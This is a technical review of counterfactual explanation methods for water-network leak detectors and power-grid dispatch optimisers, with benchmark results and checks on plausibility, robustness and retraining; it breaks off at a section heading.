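The Hanoi network is a simple benchmark in which each node stands for a whole district. It had four pressure sensors and a flow sensor at the inlet. Artelt and colleagues simulated three-month scenarios, 204 with one leak and 52 with one sensor fault. The sensor faults were noise, power loss, proportional error and slow drift. To imitate an imperfectly calibrated model, they trained the classifier on a version of the network whose pipe properties differed from those of the "real" one by up to 5% and whose demands differed by up to 10%. They report the same numbers of scenarios for training and testing. If the same events were run in both versions, the test was easier than one with new events.

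L-Town is more realistic. The experiments used its Area A, which has 661 nodes and 29 pressure sensors. The classifier was trained on 534 leaks and 377 sensor faults under artificial demand, then tested on 35 leaks and 377 faults in a version of the network with noisy, realistic demand and some closed valves.

As a baseline, they trained the same kinds of classifier on the differences between estimated and actual pressures, without computing a fingerprint. The table gives F1 scores, which have a maximum of 1 and combine precision (for leaks, the share of leak diagnoses that are right) and recall (the share of leaks that get the right diagnosis).

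| Network and classifier | Input | F1, leaks | F1, sensor faults | Recall, small leaks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hanoi, decision tree | Fingerprint | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Hanoi, decision tree | Differences | 0.70 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Hanoi, nearest neighbour | Fingerprint | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Hanoi, nearest neighbour | Differences | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| L-Town, decision tree | Fingerprint | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
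| L-Town, decision tree | Differences | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.32 |
| L-Town, nearest neighbour | Fingerprint | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| L-Town, nearest neighbour | Differences | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Fingerprints made a large difference on Hanoi. The baseline tree's perfect recall for small leaks there is misleading, because it classified nearly everything as a leak and recognised only 17% of the sensor faults. The tree with fingerprints was weak on noisy sensors, recognising 59% of them.

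On L-Town, fingerprints helped the decision tree mainly with small leaks, raising recall from 0.32 to 0.91. The test set had only 35 leaks of three sizes, so that figure is probably based on about a dozen small ones. The nearest-neighbour classifier was almost perfect with or without fingerprints, except in its recall for small leaks. So the differences alone contained nearly all the information needed for the diagnosis, and the fingerprint mostly put it in a form that a simple tree could use. Artelt and colleagues still recommend the tree because it needs less computing and because the nearest-neighbour classifier may only have memorised its examples.

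These scores show that fingerprints carry information about the type of event, but not that a person can read that information from the map or would make a better decision with it. Artelt and colleagues call a user evaluation an essential next step but have not reported one.

### Small leaks

The method can only explain an alarm once there is one. On L-Town, large leaks raised an alarm immediately, but small ones took 3,090 time steps on average. At five minutes a step, that is nearly 11 days. On Hanoi, with steps of 30 minutes, the average for small leaks was about nine hours. (This assumes that Artelt and colleagues count delays in time steps, as they did in 2022.)

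False alarms were also common in the L-Town scenarios with small leaks, where 42% of alarms appear to have been false, compared with 6% for medium leaks and none for large ones. These figures assume that the reported shares of true and false positives are shares of alarms rather than of leaks, which seems likely because they add up to 1 for every type of event. A false alarm can have a fingerprint as detailed as a real one's, because a normal record that would have prevented the alarm may exist whatever the cause.

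A better explanation method probably can't fix this. Mu and colleagues took 194 leaks from the repair register of a Chinese utility and simulated the pressure drop each would have caused. Even at the junction where the drop was easiest to see, the median was 0.0023 metres, while they put the noise of a single measurement at 0.15 metres. With a gauge at every junction, only five leaks would have caused a drop larger than the noise. Most leaks in that register were too small for any software to detect from pressure readings.

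Mu and colleagues conclude that the software should be allowed to decline to answer. On a public L-Town dataset with 33 leaks, their system identified the correct zone for only five when it had to answer every time. When it could abstain, it answered for four leaks, all correctly. For each abstention, it lists the causes it could not exclude and the checks that failed, which would be more useful to an operator than a fingerprint that reflects only noise. Four cases are very few, and the system has not yet run on a utility's live data.

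### Counterfactuals for graph-network detectors

A graph neural network suits a network of pipes because it represents sensors or junctions as linked points and uses neighbouring points to help estimate each one. Khaled, De Marinis and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Fuzzy GNNs for Leak Detection in Water Distribution Networks*, trained such models on simulated leaks in the Hanoi network. They explain a result with a rule instead of a counterfactual, for example that if pressure is high at one node and low at another, there is a 70% probability of a leak at a third. The rule gives a specific location, whereas a fingerprint only indicates one indirectly, through its largest change. The model with rules had an F1 score of 0.81 for locating leaks, against 0.86 for the ordinary version. Nobody has tested the rules with engineers either.

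Srinivasan, Ravi and colleagues (2025), a team that includes researchers at the truck manufacturer Scania, still use counterfactuals but change only the sensor signals that the detector reproduces worst. In *Counterfactual Explanation for Auto-Encoder Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, they argue that a search free to alter every signal spreads the explanation over many of them and obscures the cause.

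*Counterfactual Explanation for Anomaly Detection using Graph Neural Network* (Shi, Srinivasan and Pashami) applied this idea to a graph network later in 2025. Its detector resembles the one for water networks. It predicts each sensor's next value, scales each prediction error by that sensor's usual errors, and raises an alarm if the largest scaled error passes a threshold. Removing the alarm therefore requires bringing every scaled error within the threshold at once, as in the joint explanation. The method selects the two sensors with the largest errors and one sensor linked to them in the graph, then uses gradients to search for the smallest change to those three that removes the alarm.

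They tested it on recordings of staged attacks on two scaled-down water plants, SWaT (51 sensors) and WADI (128 sensors). The search succeeded for 97% of the alarms on SWaT, changing the readings of 5% of the sensors on average, and for 57% on WADI, changing 1%. The detector flagged only 43% of the anomalous moments on WADI, so an operator there would have had a working explanation for about a quarter of them.

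When the search could change any sensor, it did worse. On SWaT it succeeded for 90% of the alarms and changed 77% of the sensors. A perfect search would do at least as well with every sensor available, since it could still choose the same three. Selecting sensors must therefore have helped by making the problem easier for a search that stopped after 100 steps. The benefit also depends on the detector. With another graph network on SWaT, selecting sensors cut the success rate from almost 100% to 14%.

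The graph itself contributed little. Replacing the linked sensor with the one that had the third-largest error lowered the success rate on SWaT from 97.4% to 95.7% but raised it on WADI from 57.2% to 59.0%. Shi and colleagues say that their explanations improve operators' trust and speed up troubleshooting, but their experiments involved no operators.

Their worked example shows a limit of choosing sensors by the size of the error. An attacker set a flow meter on SWaT to zero, which caused a pump to switch off. The counterfactual raises both the flow reading and the pump's status. It correctly shows that both were abnormal, but not that one caused the other, so an operator might send a technician to a pump that was only responding to a false reading. *DySR-GNN* (2026), a paper on finding the causes of faults in vehicle test data, also warns that a fault may not have begun at the sensor with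 a large deviation.

Limiting the change to three sensors would also cause a problem for leaks. In the fingerprints of Artelt and colleagues, a leak is recognizable because many sensors have to change. A search that can alter only three may find no explanation for a leak, or may find one that looks like a sensor fault. A utility could avoid this by using the full fingerprint for diagnosis and showing a shortened one only when the diagnosis is a faulty sensor.

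## Explaining why a power plant was not dispatched

An optimiser picks the cheapest schedule that respects the power grid's limits, so a counterfactual has to change the inputs until a different schedule becomes the cheapest. With a pipe's risk score or a pressure alarm, by contrast, a counterfactual changes the inputs until the result crosses a cut-off.

The simplest version of the problem is economic dispatch, deciding how much each generator should produce to meet demand at the lowest total cost. If power could flow anywhere, the optimiser would follow the merit order, running the cheapest generator at full output, then the next cheapest, until supply equals demand. But a line can carry only so much power before it overheats. Suppose power from a large generator in the hills costs $10 per megawatt-hour (MWh) and power from one in a town costs $40. The town needs 150 megawatts (MW), and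 the line from the hills carries at most 100. The cheapest schedule takes 100 MW from the hills and 50 MW from the town, so the expensive generator runs even though the cheap one has spare capacity.

An optimal power flow is a dispatch calculation that includes the transmission lines. Unit commitment is the related problem of deciding which generators to switch on and off over the coming hours or days.

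### Skipped units in Great Britain

The owner of a cheap unit that stands idle may suspect unfair treatment, and such cases are central to the British debate over skips, which motivated Fritz and Bukhsh. The National Energy System Operator (NESO) balances supply and demand in Great Britain by paying units to raise or lower their output. In October 2024, after an open letter from the Battery Storage Coalition, NESO promised four short-term remedies, as Energy-Storage.news' *UK ROUNDUP* reported. In *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps*, Dyke, NESO's director of system operations, gives a skip rate of 43% for January 2025 and 32% for December 2025. NESO reported 39% for July 2026, but it has changed its counting method, so the figures may not be fully comparable.

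According to NESO's *Skip rates*, the operator already publishes reasons for passing over units, in categories such as "behind constraints". A counterfactual would also show how much conditions would have had to differ for the unit to run.

### A search with an optimiser inside it

Fritz and Bukhsh write the search as two problems, one nested in the other:

> minimise (sum over all locations of |d − d₀|)
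>
> subject to x being a cheapest schedule for demand d, and x lying in the region the user expected

Here d₀ is the actual demand at each location, d is the changed demand, and x is the resulting schedule. The outer problem is to find the smallest change in demand. The inner problem is the optimiser's own scheduling problem, solved again for each candidate d. For dispatch, the expected region contains every schedule in which the generator being explained produces at least a chosen amount, whatever the other generators produce.

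The town generator shows why the inner problem is necessary. Suppose its owner asks why it didn't produce 60 MW. A schedule with 60 MW from the town and 90 MW from the hills would meet the actual demand, so a search for any workable schedule would find that nothing had to change. But the optimiser would never choose that schedule, because 50 MW from the town and 100 MW from the hills is cheaper. The town's demand has to rise by 10 MW for the cheapest schedule to include 60 MW from the town.

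Fritz and Bukhsh allow only demand to change in their tests. They chose it because it is one of the main inputs that vary between runs of the optimiser, along with renewable output and the generators' bids.

### The five-bus example

Fritz and Bukhsh's example grid has five buses (points where lines, generators and customers connect), six lines that can each carry 240 MW, and five generators that can each produce up to 500 MW. Demand at buses 1 to 5 is 300, 480, 140, 600 and 20 MW. Generator 5 is the cheapest but produces only 233.8 MW. The user asks why it didn't produce at least 400 MW.

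The smallest change that achieves this is a rise in demand at bus 3 from 140 to 190 MW, with demand everywhere else as it was. The effect on the schedule is much larger than 50 MW:

| Generator | Price per MWh | Actual output | Output with 190 MW at bus 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $14 | 500 MW | 500 MW |
| 2 | $15 | 306 MW | 105 MW |
| 3 | $30 | 486 MW | 500 MW |
| 4 | $40 | 14 MW | 85 MW |
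| 5 | $10 | 234 MW | 400 MW |

Fritz and Bukhsh don't trace the mechanism, but one can recompute the flows from the network's public data. Generator 3 supplies the first 14 MW of extra demand at bus 3, and generator 5's output doesn't change. Generator 3 is then at its maximum, so any further demand leaves bus 3 with less power to send on to bus 4. Because power divides among all available paths according to their electrical properties, this shifts the flows around the whole network. The cheapest schedule within the limits then uses generator 5 in place of much of generator 2's output, and each further megawatt of demand at bus 3 raises generator 5's output by about 4.6 MW.

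Four lines were full in the factual case. The usual way to compare them is by shadow price, which is how much total cost would fall if a line could carry one more megawatt. Line 4–5 had the highest shadow price, at $53.2. Fritz and Bukhsh find it interesting that the counterfactual still leaves line 4–5 full and relieves line 1–4 instead.

In the recomputed flows, one more megawatt of capacity on line 4–5 would raise generator 5's output by between 5 and 6 MW. One more megawatt on line 1–4 would reduce its output by almost 5 MW, because the optimiser could use more of the power entering at bus 1. The counterfactual is correct about demand, but a reader could easily conclude from it that line 1–4 had been limiting generator 5. The shadow price was the better guide to which line was limiting it.

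This explanation is informative because it links the plant's low output to where demand was located that hour and to the network's limits. It also shows that the decision was close, since 50 MW is about 3% of total demand. Nobody would act on it by asking customers at bus 3 to use another 50 MW. An owner could check the claim only with access to the optimiser and its data.

Allowing only demand to change also leaves out information the owner would want. If only generator 5's price could change, the counterfactual would be a cut from $10 to about $7.58 per MWh. Fritz and Bukhsh note that their approach to dispatch could handle bids in the same way. The owner could use the price explanation when preparing the next bid, though a regulator checking the system operator's conduct might prefer the one based on demand.

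### Ties and what-if runs

At exactly $7.58, many schedules tie for cheapest, with generator 5 anywhere between 234 and 487 MW. Because of such ties, Kurtz, Birbil and den Hertog (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Linear Optimization*, distinguish weak counterfactuals, where at least one of the cheapest schedules is guaranteed to meet the user's expectation, from strong ones, where all of them are. A price of $7.58 is a weak counterfactual, so the owner might cut the bid to that level and see no change. Any price slightly below $7.58 would be strong, but there is no smallest strong cut, because a price even closer to $7.58 would also work.

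Fritz and Bukhsh use the weak formulation. In a market where several batteries offer the same price, its explanation could be that different demand would have brought an owner's battery into the schedule, even though the optimiser might equally well have chosen someone else's.

Kurtz and colleagues also define a relative counterfactual, which accepts any schedule that costs no more than a set multiple of the present one. It is much easier to compute because the schedule no longer has to be the cheapest. They recommend using counterfactuals together with ordinary what-if runs, which force the desired outcome and calculate the extra cost. In the five-bus network, generator 5 could run at 400 MW with the actual demand, but this would cost about $400 (1.4%) more an hour. For many owners, that extra cost may be the clearest explanation of why their unit didn't run.

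### Switching generators on

Unit commitment can also produce schedules that appear to ignore the merit order. A generator may need hours to change its output, have a high minimum output, or have to stay on for some time once it has started. Fritz and Bukhsh illustrate this with three generators and a 24-hour demand profile:

- Generator 1 costs $10 per MWh but can change its output by only 10 MW an hour.
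- Generator 2 costs $20 and can change by 40 MW an hour.
- Generator 3 costs $50 and can change by 100 MW an hour.

Generator 1 runs all day. Generator 2 covers the evening peak, but the optimiser uses the more expensive generator 3 for the morning peak. The user asks why generator 2 wasn't on at 8:00. The counterfactual explanation is that it would have been on if total demand at 7:00 had been about 18 MW lower.

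Generators 1 and 2 can together raise their output by at most 50 MW an hour, so they can't meet a steeper rise in demand on their own. If demand at 7:00 were lower, the rise from 6:00 would be gentler and generator 2 could replace generator 3. This small change would alter the schedule between 5:00 and 14:00. An engineer learns from this that generator 2 was ruled out because demand rose too fast in the morning, which is hard to see by comparing prices.

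### Exact and faster searches

Solving the inner problem for every possible demand would take far too long, so for dispatch, Fritz and Bukhsh replace it with conditions that hold only at a cheapest schedule. One condition requires every limit either to be reached or to have a shadow price of zero. This is awkward because it gives the solver an either/or choice for each limit, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the size of the network.

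They tried three methods. The first passes the either/or choices directly to a standard solver and gives exact answers. The second represents each choice with a yes/no variable, which requires an assumed maximum for every shadow price, and they set this at ten times the highest value on record. The third, the data-driven heuristic, adds information from 5,000 solved cases. If a limit was always reached or never reached in those cases, the heuristic fixes it that way, which leaves the solver fewer choices.

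Unit commitment has no equivalent set of conditions, because switching a generator on is a yes/no decision in the inner problem. The exact method instead finds the smallest demand change for which the desired schedule beats every on/off pattern collected so far, then runs the real optimiser on the changed demand. If the optimiser returns another pattern, the method adds it to the collection and repeats. The heuristic version fixes any on/off decision that never varied in 500 past days, and only searches changes no larger than the one needed to match demand on the nearest qualifying past day.

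The dispatch tests used nine benchmark networks with 5 to 300 buses, and the unit commitment tests used six of these. Each network had 200 questions, with a limit of ten minutes per question. The table shows the larger networks and one small network where the heuristic did badly. "Change" is the average size of the demand change as a share of peak demand.

| Problem and network | Exact: solved | Exact: mean time | Exact: change | Heuristic: solved | Heuristic: mean time | Heuristic: change |
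| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dispatch, 30 buses | 200 | 0.06 s | 5.8% | 200 | 0.01 s | 21.1% |
| Dispatch, 89 buses | 200 | 5.9 s | 2.7% | 200 | 0.3 s | 2.7% |
| Dispatch, 118 buses | 153 | 63 s | 0.9% | 200 | 6.0 s | 1.3% |
| Dispatch, 300 buses | 0 | – | – | 200 | 6.6 s | 0.7% |
| Commitment, 118 buses | 190 | 40 s | 0.1% | 193 | 30 s | 0.8% |
| Commitment, 300 buses | 162 | 112 s | 0.2% | 183 | 25 s | 0.3% |

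For dispatch on the largest network, only the heuristic returned any answers, the slowest in 29 seconds. That is fast enough for a control room to answer an owner's query, but nobody knows how close those answers are to the smallest possible change, because there is no exact result to compare them with. On the 30-bus network, which has an exact result, the heuristic's changes were more than three times as large as necessary. Most of the excess came from the second method, on which the heuristic builds, and Fritz and Bukhsh suspect that some of the assumed maximum shadow prices were too low. An explanation with an unnecessarily large change still passes when it is checked by running the optimiser, but it makes a plant that was close to being dispatched seem far from it.

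In unit commitment, Fritz and Bukhsh report that the heuristic's changes were on average only 13% larger than the exact ones, but in the worst case the change was about 31 times as large.

The exact method worked better on unit commitment than theory would suggest. Engelhardt, Kurtz and colleagues (2025) proved in *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems* that finding counterfactuals for optimisers with whole-number decisions can remain hard even if a solver could answer the original problem instantly. Their exact methods took up to a few hours on problems with 40 items. Fritz and Bukhsh had an easier task. Their unit-commitment model ignores transmission lines, so the search could change only 24 hourly demand totals. They expect that changing demand separately at every bus could quickly make the exact method impractical.

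Fritz and Bukhsh also compared their answers with the nearest past case that met the user's expectation, similar to the approach used for pipes and water alarms. On the 118-bus dispatch problem, the exact changes averaged only 2.4% of the distance to that case. This probably overstates the advantage over a real archive, because they drew the demand at each location at random between 0 and 120% of its normal value. Real demand tends to rise and fall together across locations, so real past hours should resemble each other more.

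All the tests used computer-generated questions instead of questions from owners and regulators. They therefore show how quickly the methods can find an answer and how small a change the answer involves, but not whether anyone would accept it as a reason.

### The simplified grid behind the answer

An exact counterfactual is exact for the optimiser's model of the grid. For dispatch, Fritz and Bukhsh use the "DC" optimal power flow, a linear approximation of the alternating-current (AC) grid. It ignores power lost in the lines, voltage differences, and reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing useful work but still uses line capacity. *Graph Machine Learning* (2026) notes that practical applications often use linear approximations because the full problem is so hard to solve, although these approximations can seriously reduce accuracy.

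*Solutions of DC OPF are Never AC Feasible* (Baker, 2019) proves that under mild assumptions no schedule from this model satisfies the full AC equations. In the model, total generation equals total demand, but in a real grid generation has to be higher to cover losses. Baker also showed that the solution still fails after a correction for losses. Grid operators therefore adjust the schedule before using it. *Quantifying the Cost of Restoring AC Feasibility for Approximate Optimal Power Flow* (Johnson and Shin, 2026) estimates the smallest adjustment that would work for each network in a large benchmark set. On average, the adjustment changed the output of generators with 15.6% of total capacity and raised costs by 1.10%. The two schedules in the what-if run for generator 5 differ in cost by 1.4%, so the adjustment could plausibly matter as much as the difference the explanation is about.

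Adjusting a schedule to work under AC power flow is usually easier when the optimiser sets only output levels. *Modeling to Generate Alternatives for Robustness* (2025) points out that fixing the on/off decisions may leave no workable AC schedule. A counterfactual for unit commitment could therefore describe a schedule that the real grid couldn't have delivered.

Other simplifications matter more for skips. NESO runs the grid to survive a fault on a double circuit, which can leave less room on the lines than their thermal limits allow. Fritz and Bukhsh leave such security rules for later work, so their explanations don't cover the schedule changes needed to prepare for a fault. NESO's *Skip Rate RCA Outcomes*, an analysis of why skips occur, found strong effects from units held ready to correct the grid's frequency, contracted reserves, and choices between zones of the grid. Fritz and Bukhsh's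 models include none of these. The speed at which units can change output decides their unit-commitment example, but NESO's analysis found that it had no measurable relationship with skips on its own.

NESO's counting method also excludes capacity that control rooms couldn't use because of line constraints. The five-bus example would therefore explain many of these exclusions better than it would explain the remaining skips. Some of the remaining skips are deliberate choices that a single-hour model can't represent. For example, a battery behind a congested line may try to export again after each instruction to stop, so engineers sometimes pass over its cheaper offer to keep total costs down over the whole period of congestion.

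Errors in the data pass into the explanation just as easily. Suppose line 4–5 in the five-bus network can carry 265 MW, but someone entered 240. With the correct limit, generator 5 would have produced 400 MW at the actual demand. The search would still return the extra 50 MW at bus 3, and running the optimiser again would confirm it, because both use the wrong limit. An outsider would have trouble finding such an error, since NESO says it can't currently publish its constraint data, which are sensitive and subject to market-integrity rules.

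## Checking that a counterfactual is plausible and stable

Running the model on a counterfactual shows that the stated change would alter today's output for this case. It doesn't show whether such a case could exist, or whether the explanation will still hold after someone recalibrates a sensor or retrains the model. An analyst can check much of this before an operator sees the explanation:

| Check | Test | Sign of failure |
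| --- | --- | --- |
| Data support | Count the recorded cases near the counterfactual | There are few or none |
| Link to real cases | Look for a route to a correctly classified case that never leaves the target outcome | There is no route |
| Unneeded changes | Restore the changed inputs one at a time | The target outcome still holds |
| Input errors | Repeat the search with slightly different inputs | The explanation names another input |
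| Inexact execution | Shift the counterfactual slightly | The original decision returns |
| Other models | Run the counterfactual on retrained or equally accurate models | Some give the original decision |
| Delay | Update the case to the date when the change would take effect | The original decision returns |

### Counterfactuals with no data around them

The closest counterfactual for the invented flagged pipe makes it 13.6 years younger and keeps its one break a year. Suppose the register has no pipe under 50 years old with more than 0.5 breaks a year. The counterfactual would then be a 46-year-old pipe that breaks at least twice as often as any recorded pipe of its age, so the model's score for it would be an extrapolation.

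The search doesn't avoid such combinations, because the distance treats each input separately. *FACE* (Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues, 2019) points out that classifiers tend to be less reliable where data are sparse, especially near a decision boundary, which is where the closest counterfactuals lie. If the analyst rules out combinations missing from the register and holds the inspection fixed, the closest counterfactual becomes a pipe 10 years younger with 2.7 metres less pressure. The scaled distance rises only from 0.91 to 1.00, but the engineer now has two changes to consider.

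More complex models can also assign small pockets of inputs to the target outcome with no training case to support it. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, call a counterfactual in such a pocket unjustified. A counterfactual is justified if a continuous path connects it to a training case that the model correctly assigns to the target outcome, and the model gives that outcome at every point on the path.

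To find the pockets, Laugel and colleagues sampled many points around each test case, out to the nearest correctly classified case with the other outcome. They grouped neighbouring points that the model assigned to that outcome, then extended each group outwards until it reached a real case or stopped growing. The groups that stopped growing were the unjustified pockets.

Between 29% and 81% of test cases had a pocket nearby, depending on the dataset and model. On housing data, the figure was 63% for a random forest and 29% for a support vector classifier, which has a smoother decision boundary. On criminal recidivism data, 27% of the candidate counterfactuals around an average case were unjustified.

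Laugel and colleagues then ran three existing search methods on the cases where at least a quarter of the candidates were unjustified. The share of justified results ranged from 63%, on the small iris flower dataset, to 100%. On the housing and recidivism data, at least 84% were justified, so the methods usually avoided the pockets even without checking for them.

The invented pipe model always passes this test because logistic regression has no unjustified counterfactuals by design. The 46-year-old pipe shows that a counterfactual can pass the test and still be implausible. The test also needs training data, which a utility may not have for a vendor's software.

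### The relation to adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a model misclassifies it. In a well-known case, an image classifier classified a 3-D printed turtle as a rifle. Finding a counterfactual explanation involves the same search for a small change that alters the output, so the explanation may merely show how to fool the model.

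*Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) proves that for models that are linear near the case, the Wachter method and two standard attacks give identical answers under certain settings. It also compares how strongly explanation methods and attacks changed each input, using data on income and bail decisions. The average rank correlation was between 0.90 and 1.00 when the explanation method and the attack both used gradients or both used generative models, and between 0.63 and 0.86 otherwise. Both kinds of method could change every input, so the similarity may be lower when an analyst locks some inputs.

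Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, regard counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples as formally equivalent and argue that they differ in whether the inputs mean anything to people. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, disagrees because an adversarial example has to be misclassified and a counterfactual does not. A model that never made mistakes would therefore still have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples.

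Freiesleben's distinction is more useful to an operator because it identifies what to check, namely whether the model is right about the counterfactual. Suppose a search clears a leak alarm by shifting 29 pressure readings by a few centimetres each. If a hydraulic engineer would still see a leak in the altered readings, the search has found a weakness in the detector rather than a description of normal operation. Freiesleben expects this more often with many loosely structured inputs, such as the pixels of an image, because the training data cover few of the possible combinations. Nobody can look up the true risk of a hypothetical version of a single pipe, so the analyst has to rely on how well the data support that version.

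### What density constraints cost

One remedy is to accept only counterfactuals in regions where real cases are common. In *Convex Density Constraints for Computing Plausible Counterfactual Explanations*, Artelt and Hammer (2020) model the training cases with the target outcome as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters. They find the closest acceptable point in each cluster and keep the nearest overall. This raised the computing time only from about 30 to 70 milliseconds per case, but the counterfactuals were much further from the original cases. The table gives median distances, which are comparable only within a row because each dataset has its own units.

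| Dataset | Linear model, closest | Linear model, plausible | Decision tree, closest | Decision tree, plausible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iris flowers | 1.80 | 4.06 | 1.19 | 4.06 |
| House prices | 5.0 | 9.54 | 0.01 | 14.92 |
| Breast cancer | 33.26 | 81.47 | 0.01 | 22.27 |
| Wine | 5.19 | 49.59 | 3.92 | 66.92 |

Part of the extra distance comes from a strict threshold. Artelt and Hammer required a density at least as high as that of the median training case with the target outcome, so about half of those real cases would have failed. A utility could set a lower threshold and get closer counterfactuals. The extra distance also doesn't always make a counterfactual much more plausible. For the linear model on house prices, the distance nearly doubled, but the median density increased only about fourfold.

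On images of handwritten digits, most counterfactuals generated without the constraint still looked like the original digit, much as adversarial examples do, whereas most of those generated with it looked like the requested digit. Artelt and Hammer judged this by looking at samples and left a user study for later.

They also proved that if two classifiers are accurate enough around a case, they have the same plausible counterfactual, which is the nearest well-supported point with the target outcome. This probably explains why both models have a distance of 4.06 on the iris data. A strictly plausible counterfactual may therefore describe the data more than the model. It can show an engineer what an unflagged pipe looks like, but not how easily this model's output changes. On the house price data, a change of 0.01 was typically enough to alter the tree's decision, which someone responsible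 for the model would want to know.

### Paths through real cases

A counterfactual can resemble many real cases and still be out of reach from the factual case. Poyiadzi and colleagues therefore look for a path of small steps between real cases. Their method, FACE, works as follows:

1. Connect every pair of recorded cases that are close enough to each other.
2. Give each connection a cost that increases with its length and with how rare cases are around its midpoint.
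3. Remove connections that describe impossible changes.
4. Select the recorded cases that have the target outcome with enough confidence and lie in dense enough regions.
5. Find the cheapest path from the factual case to any of them.

FACE returns a real case, but not always the nearest one. In the paper's illustration, it selects a more distant counterfactual because a continuous band of real cases connects it to the original case, while a gap separates the original case from a closer counterfactual. The tests used artificial data and handwritten digits, and did not measure how much distance the method adds.

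For infrastructure, the third step matters most. A path from the flagged pipe to a 50-year-old one would consist of real pipes, but no crew can make a pipe younger. If the analyst removes every connection that lowers the age, the remaining paths rely on other changes, such as lower pressure. The analyst can then see from a path whether the utility already runs similar pipes at each intermediate pressure.

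FACE can return only recorded cases, which Artelt and Hammer consider a major drawback where data are sparse. With large registers, it can need too much memory. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) reports that one implementation needs memory proportional to the square of the number of cases, so the paper's experiments used only a sample. For the 290,000 pipe records in the study by Hayslep and colleagues, the full pairwise table would have about 84 billion entries.

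In *FCx*, Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos (2026) argue that methods that produce realistic counterfactuals with small changes still often suggest ones that nobody could make. Their generative model combines strict rules from experts with softer ones that it infers from the data. A water utility's strict rules could include the minimum pressure its customers need.

### Small errors in the inputs

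Suppose a gauge reads 61.5 metres at the flagged pipe instead of 60. The log-odds rise from 0 to 0.06, so the pipe would have to be 15.6 years younger to leave the list. That change has a scaled distance of 1.04, slightly more than the 1.00 for "not inspected". A 1.5-metre error in the pressure reading therefore changes the explanation from the pipe's age to its inspection, although the probability of failure rises only from 0.50 to 0.51.

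*Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues, 2021) measured this kind of instability by adding random noise to every input and recomputing the counterfactual. With a linear model on the wine data, the closest counterfactual moved by a median of 10.16, but the plausible one moved by only 1.87. The plausible counterfactual's advantage was much smaller on the breast cancer data (24.04 for the closest, 22.48 for the plausible) and the digits (53.71 and 48.78). The noise had a standard deviation of 1 on every input, which isn't necessarily small.

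They also proved that instability grows with the number of inputs. When a linear model has two outcomes, the noise is this size and distance is measured in a straight line, the closest counterfactual moves by an expected squared distance of d − 1, where d is the number of inputs. That is 3 for the pipe model's four inputs and 28 for 29 pressure sensors.

This result is less serious than it sounds, because the noise moves the factual case itself by an expected squared distance of d, and the counterfactual mostly moves with it. Under those assumptions, the change from the factual case to the counterfactual keeps its direction and varies only in length. An operator reads the change ("10.2 metres less pressure"), so a stability check should compare the stated changes instead of the counterfactual points. The switch from age to inspection would count as a failure under either comparison.

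A utility may also make the change imprecisely. If it lowers the pressure by 10.0 metres instead of 10.2, the probability is 0.401 and the pipe stays on the list. *Exploring Energy Landscapes for Minimal Counterfactual Explanations* (Evangelatos, Veroni and colleagues, 2025) describes a search, tested on cybersecurity data, that includes a check for small shifts. It shifts the finished counterfactual slightly and searches again if a combined measure of the change's size and the distance to the target differs too much. This check could miss the pipe's problem because the search stops very close to the cut-off, where a tiny shift can switch the decision while barely affecting the measure. Rerunning the model on the shifted inputs to see whether the decision changes is a more direct test.

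### Retraining and delay

Suppose the utility retrains the pipe model on another year of breaks. The pressure coefficient falls from 0.04 to 0.035, and the constant rises from −6 to −5.7. The flagged pipe still has log-odds of 0 and a probability of 0.50, so someone reading the replacement list couldn't tell that the explanation has changed. But lowering the pressure by 10.2 metres now reduces the log-odds by only 0.357, which gives a probability of 0.41 and leaves the pipe flagged. Clearing the pipe would take a reduction of 11.6 metres, whereas "13.6 years younger" still works because the age coefficient hasn't changed.

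Ferrario and Loi (2020), in *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events*, describe the same problem for loans. An applicant makes the recommended change, but the bank has since retrained its model and refuses again. They discuss Wachter and colleagues' proposal that the bank could agree in advance to honour the explanation for a set period. Ferrario and Loi also suggest keeping a history of the counterfactuals people have received and using it to handle such cases.

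A bank can keep a promise to grant a loan, but a utility can't promise that a pipe won't burst. Ferrario and Loi also treat a rejection by the retrained model as an error, whereas a new pipe model may correctly give pressure less weight than the old one did. For a utility, the history is more useful as a test. Before a new model goes live, an analyst can rerun every counterfactual that influenced a pending job and tell the engineers which ones no longer work.

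A counterfactual can also stop being valid even if the model isn't retrained. If it takes a year to arrange the lower pressure, the pipe will be 61 years old. The original model will then give it a probability of 0.407 after a 10.2-metre reduction, so the pipe will still be on the list. Other inputs may change too, for instance if the pipe breaks again.

A safety margin makes a counterfactual more stable but requires a larger change. Aiming for a probability of 0.38 instead of 0.40 means reducing the pressure by 12.3 metres, which increases the scaled distance from 1.28 to 1.54. The counterfactual then still holds after either the retraining or the year's delay, but not after both, which together raise the probability to 0.401.

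### Models that are equally accurate

A utility might also be choosing between the two versions of the pipe model, which may have the same accuracy if they disagree on few pipes. Laugel and colleagues show this with a random forest and a support vector classifier that both had an accuracy of 0.78 on the same flower data. The forest had a small unsupported pocket among cases of another class, while the support vector classifier had a large unsupported region far from any data. A counterfactual could land in either place, and the utility couldn't detect this risk from accuracy alone.

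The distances Artelt and Hammer report also vary with the model. On house prices, the median distance to the closest counterfactual was 5.0 for the linear model and 0.01 for the decision tree. They don't report the models' accuracy, so we can't tell whether the two models were equally good.

An analyst can train several models on different samples of the records, keep those that perform about equally well, and run the counterfactual on all of them. A pressure reduction of 11.6 metres clears the flagged pipe under both versions of the invented model, while 10.2 metres works under only one. Agreement between the models shows that the explanation doesn't depend on the particular sample used for training, but they may all have learned from the same mistake in the records.

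### Several correct counterfactuals

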